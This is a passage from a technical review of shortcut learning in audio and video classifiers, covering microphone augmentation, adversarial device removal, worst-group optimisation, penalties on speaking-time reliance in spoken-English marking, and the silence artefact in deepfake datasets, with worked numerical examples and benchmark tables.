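Added noise hides a difference in background hiss only if the noise is loud enough. If the hiss in the pauses is at −50 dB for one class and −70 dB for the other, adding noise at −70 dB to every file still leaves a difference of 17 dB. Noise at −40 dB shrinks the difference to 0.4 dB, but it also covers breaths and quiet consonants that may be real evidence. Developers also have to add the noise equally often to every class, or the noise will predict the label.

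### Imitating other microphones

Developers can prepare a model for unfamiliar devices by applying the measured frequency responses of other microphones to the training clips. *Device-Robust Acoustic Scene Classification via Impulse Response Augmentation* (2023) found that this greatly improved accuracy on devices absent from the training data. RawBoost, which *Explainability by Design* uses in its work on fake voices, instead adds random filtering and distortion, short bursts of noise, and steady noise.

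The 2025 DCASE results are more mixed. The test included five devices that were not in the training data. One was a real consumer device, and the organisers imitated the other four by applying measured responses to recordings from the high-quality recorder. DCASE (2025) published every system's accuracy on each device. The table shows the results for four systems, with the four imitated devices averaged.

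| System | Devices in the training data | New imitated devices | New real device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (Karasin_JKU) | 64.1% | 58.3% | 47.5% |
| Sixth-placed team (Li_NTU) | 60.5% | 56.1% | 53.0% |
| Eleventh-placed team (Zhou_XJTLU) | 60.0% | 46.0% | 49.3% |
| Baseline | 55.4% | 49.4% | 47.5% |

The winner beat the baseline by about 9 points on the imitated devices but only matched it on the real one. It had trained with imitated microphones, so its training resembled the way the organisers had made the imitated test devices. A real device also adds its own noise, distortion and processing. These differences can't fully explain the result, because the Li_NTU team also imitated microphones and beat the baseline by 5.5 points on the real device. One real device is too few to rank the methods.

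Most teams also adapted their model to each known device, because the competition revealed which device had recorded each clip. Karasin, Olariu and colleagues (2025) describe this step in their technical report on the winning system. Adapting the baseline this way raised its average accuracy from 50.7% to 51.9%. This requires a separate model for every known device and does not improve accuracy on new ones.

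The method also depends on knowing where a clip comes from. In *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification*, Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues (2026) tested a system with separate settings for each collection of recordings. It was 63.8% accurate when given the collection each clip came from, and 52.5% accurate when it had to infer the collection.

Adapting a model to each device would worsen the shortcut in a dataset where the device predicts the label. If 90% of the clips from microphone A are positive, a model adapted to A can reach 90% accuracy on them by labelling every clip "positive".

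### Hiding the device from the network

Adversarial training tries to remove information about the device from the embedding. A network produces an embedding, from which one small classifier predicts the label and another predicts the device. Training looks for the values that solve

min over θ_e, θ_y and max over θ_d of: L_label(θ_e, θ_y) − λ L_device(θ_e, θ_d)

Here θ_e, θ_y and θ_d are the weights of the embedding network, the label classifier and the device classifier. L_label and L_device are the two classifiers' losses, and λ sets how strongly to hide the device. The device classifier learns to identify the device from the embeddings, while the embedding network learns to produce embeddings that make this harder.

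A gradient-reversal layer between the embedding and the device classifier lets ordinary training produce an embedding that predicts the label but makes the recording device harder to identify. The layer passes the embedding on unchanged, but multiplies the gradients coming back from the device classifier by −λ. Suppose a small increase in one weight in the embedding network would lower the label loss by 0.3 and the device loss by 0.5. With λ = 1, the increase would change the objective by −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so training reduces the weight even though increasing it would improve label prediction.

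Hiding the device completely can remove real evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips, 450 of microphone A's 500 clips are positive, but only 50 of microphone B's 500 are. A perfect classifier would label 450 of A's clips and 50 of B's as positive, and this difference would reveal the microphone. To hide the microphone, the classifier has to label the same number of clips from each as positive, for example 250. It then misses at least 200 of A's positives and wrongly labels at least 200 of B's negatives as positive, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%.

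Developers can avoid this by hiding the recording device only within each class, so that patients recorded on device A look like patients recorded on device B. This requires patients recorded on both devices. Even when it seems to work, a stronger device classifier might find traces of the device that the one used in training missed.

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, used reversed gradients to edit pictures before classification. A small network repaints the part of the picture that the classifier relies on most, and is penalised for changing too much. In one test, every training picture had a dot whose colour revealed the class. The classifier was 28.5% accurate on clean pictures without the editing network and 70.5% with it, close to the 75.1% it reached after training without dots. On data without shortcuts, the method reduced accuracy little or not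 at all.

The method worked less well when the shortcut was a watermark across the whole picture. It raised accuracy only from 52.4% to 61.0%, compared with 78.9% for training without watermarks. A similar method for audio would probably be less effective against device signatures than against clicks, which resemble the dot, because a microphone's frequency response affects the whole file, like the watermark.

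### Optimising for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which lets a model sacrifice a small group of clips. Worst-group optimisation sorts the clips by label and recording condition, and minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

min over θ of: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

In the same 1,000 clips, the groups are 450 positives and 50 negatives from A, and 50 positives and 450 negatives from B. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the more common label for each microphone has an average loss of 0.33. In the two small groups, it assigns only 0.1 to the correct label, so the loss there is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. A model that uses a cue in the voice that is right for 80% of each group has a loss of 0.50 in all four. Worst-group training therefore favours the voice cue, whereas ordinary training favours the microphone, and the switch lowers accuracy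 on this dataset from 90% to 80%.

The method requires a label for each clip's recording condition and at least a few clips that break the pattern. If a group has only 50 clips, a large network can also memorise them without learning the voice cue.

When nobody documented the recording conditions, developers can give less weight to examples that a very small network already classifies correctly, assuming these contain a shortcut. *Localized Shortcut Removal* points out that this may fail if much of the dataset contains the shortcut. The method also reduces the weight of examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

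### Limiting a cue that is partly legitimate

Some cues should have a limited influence on a score. Learners who speak English well tend to say more, so speaking time is some evidence of ability, but a marking program that relies on it too heavily rewards people for rambling. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) used human markers as the reference in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*. They measured how closely the ranking of learners by speaking time matches their ranking by score, using Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when there is no relation.

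The correlation between speaking time and human scores was 0.450. For a program built on wav2vec 2.0, it was 0.705, higher than the program's 0.612 correlation with the human scores it was supposed to reproduce. Gao and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training loss:

L = −ρ(program's scores, human scores) + λ ρ(program's scores, speaking time)

With λ at about 0.17, the correlation between the program's scores and speaking time fell to the human level, with what the researchers call a moderate loss of accuracy. Lowering that correlation from 0.705 to 0.450 reduces the penalty in the formula by 0.17 × 0.255, or about 0.043, so training should not lower the correlation with human scores by more than about that amount. The loss on new recordings could be somewhat different.

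The penalty had little effect on the link between the scores and a speech recogniser's confidence in its transcript until λ became large. This suggests the penalty acted mainly on speaking time and related measures. The method also worked for a program that marks transcripts and had relied too much on word count.

A large language model that was not trained on the marking data agreed with human markers almost as well as that program did (0.755 compared with 0.761), and its scores followed word count less closely (0.733 compared with 0.874). Good marking therefore did not require relying so heavily on length.

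Gao and colleagues did not test whether a learner who repeats the same sentences would still get a higher score. The correlation could match the human level even if rambling still raised scores. The penalty also requires developers to know which cue to measure.

### Training on real examples only

A model cannot learn an accidental difference between real and fake examples if its training data contain no fakes. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) trained a model only on real videos after finding a shortcut in two widely used deepfake video datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-DeepFake1M. The fake videos start with a very brief silence, which alone separated real from fake with an AUC above 98% in both datasets. Detectors trained on both real and fake videos relied on this silence and did worse when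 the researchers trimmed it.

Their alternative learns from real videos how speech and lip movements match, and flags videos where they match poorly. It scored 85.2% on the official test, compared with 99.9% for training on both real and fake videos. Some of the 99.9% probably came from the silence, so the gap overstates how much real evidence the method loses.

The approach may flag a real video with badly synchronised sound as fake, and miss a manipulation that keeps the sound and lips well matched. *Generalizing Video DeepFake Detection by Self-generated Audio-Visual Pseudo-Fakes* (2026) adds artificial mismatches, made from real videos, to the training data. The average AUC across three datasets rose from 93.9% to 95.5%, almost entirely because of one dataset, where it rose from 87.9% to 93.6%. Adding these mismatches brings back a second class of training examples, so the editing that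 creates them must not leave a trace that a model can use instead of the mismatch.

### When more data helps

More data weakens a shortcut only if the new recordings break the link between artefact and label. In the dataset of 1,000 clips, the microphone predicts 90% of the labels and the voice cue 80%. Ten thousand more clips from the same two places would leave both figures unchanged. But if the developers add *n* clips in which microphone and label are unrelated, the microphone rule is right on half of them, and its accuracy becomes

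(900 + 0.5n) / (1,000 + n)

This falls below 80% once *n* exceeds 333. Above that number, a model that optimally combines the two cues follows the voice whenever they disagree. A real network may need more such clips, because the microphone is easier to detect than the voice cue.

An added dataset may have the same imbalance, as the ASVspoof 5 training files did when Rubio and colleagues added them to the 2019 data. A dataset that supplies mostly one class can also create a new shortcut, because anything distinctive about its recordings then predicts that class.

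With its defences in place, SEAM's AUC on job interviews rose from 0.899 to 0.971 when Kovalev and Manocha tripled the training data to 240 hours per class and trained for longer. They did not repeat the experiment without the defences, so the result does not show whether more data alone would have helped.

Schmid and colleagues report that varied data helped the winning team in the DCASE competition. The team first trained its network on 76,115 crowdsourced recordings, mostly from Korea, which raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the development data. But the finished system did no better than the baseline on the new real device.

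### Why the old benchmark score falls

If a benchmark contains the same shortcut as the training data, a model's score falls when it stops using the shortcut. The score also falls when a repair destroys useful information, so developers cannot use the benchmark to tell a good repair from a bad one. They need a test in which the artefact and the label are unrelated. The table shows results on both tests for the microphone example, with a damaging repair that leaves the voice cue only 70% accurate.

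| Model | Old benchmark | Artefact and label unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the microphone | 90% | 50% |
| Repaired, voice cue intact | 80% | 80% |
| Repaired, voice cue damaged | 70% | 70% |

Both repairs improve the score on the unrelated test, so an improvement there does not prove that a repair was harmless. Developers can see the 10 points lost to the damaging repair only by comparing it with the better one.

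Kovalev and Manocha built such a test from 720 job-interview clips. Of these, 149 clean and 187 mixed-quality clips were scripted, and 161 clean and 223 mixed-quality clips were spontaneous. The rule "clean means scripted" classifies 372 of the clips correctly, or 52%. SEAM's defences lowered the AUC on the original test data but raised it on these clips, as expected if the defences mainly removed a shortcut.

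Without new recordings, developers can calculate accuracy separately for each combination of label and device and average the results. This gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones but makes the estimate less precise. A 200-clip test set with the proportions of the microphone example has only 10 clips in each of the two rare groups. If the model is right on 80% of the clips in each group, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 6 for ordinary accuracy. The margin is larger still if several clips come from the same speaker.

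Developers can test whether a cleaning step removes useful information by applying it to data in which the artefact never predicted the label, then retraining the model. Any loss of accuracy must then have a cause other than the loss of the shortcut, such as damage to the speech. The Mandarin Alzheimer's recordings came close to providing this test for the Pitt corpus, because their silences revealed little about the diagnosis. The same processing hardly changed accuracy on whole recordings.
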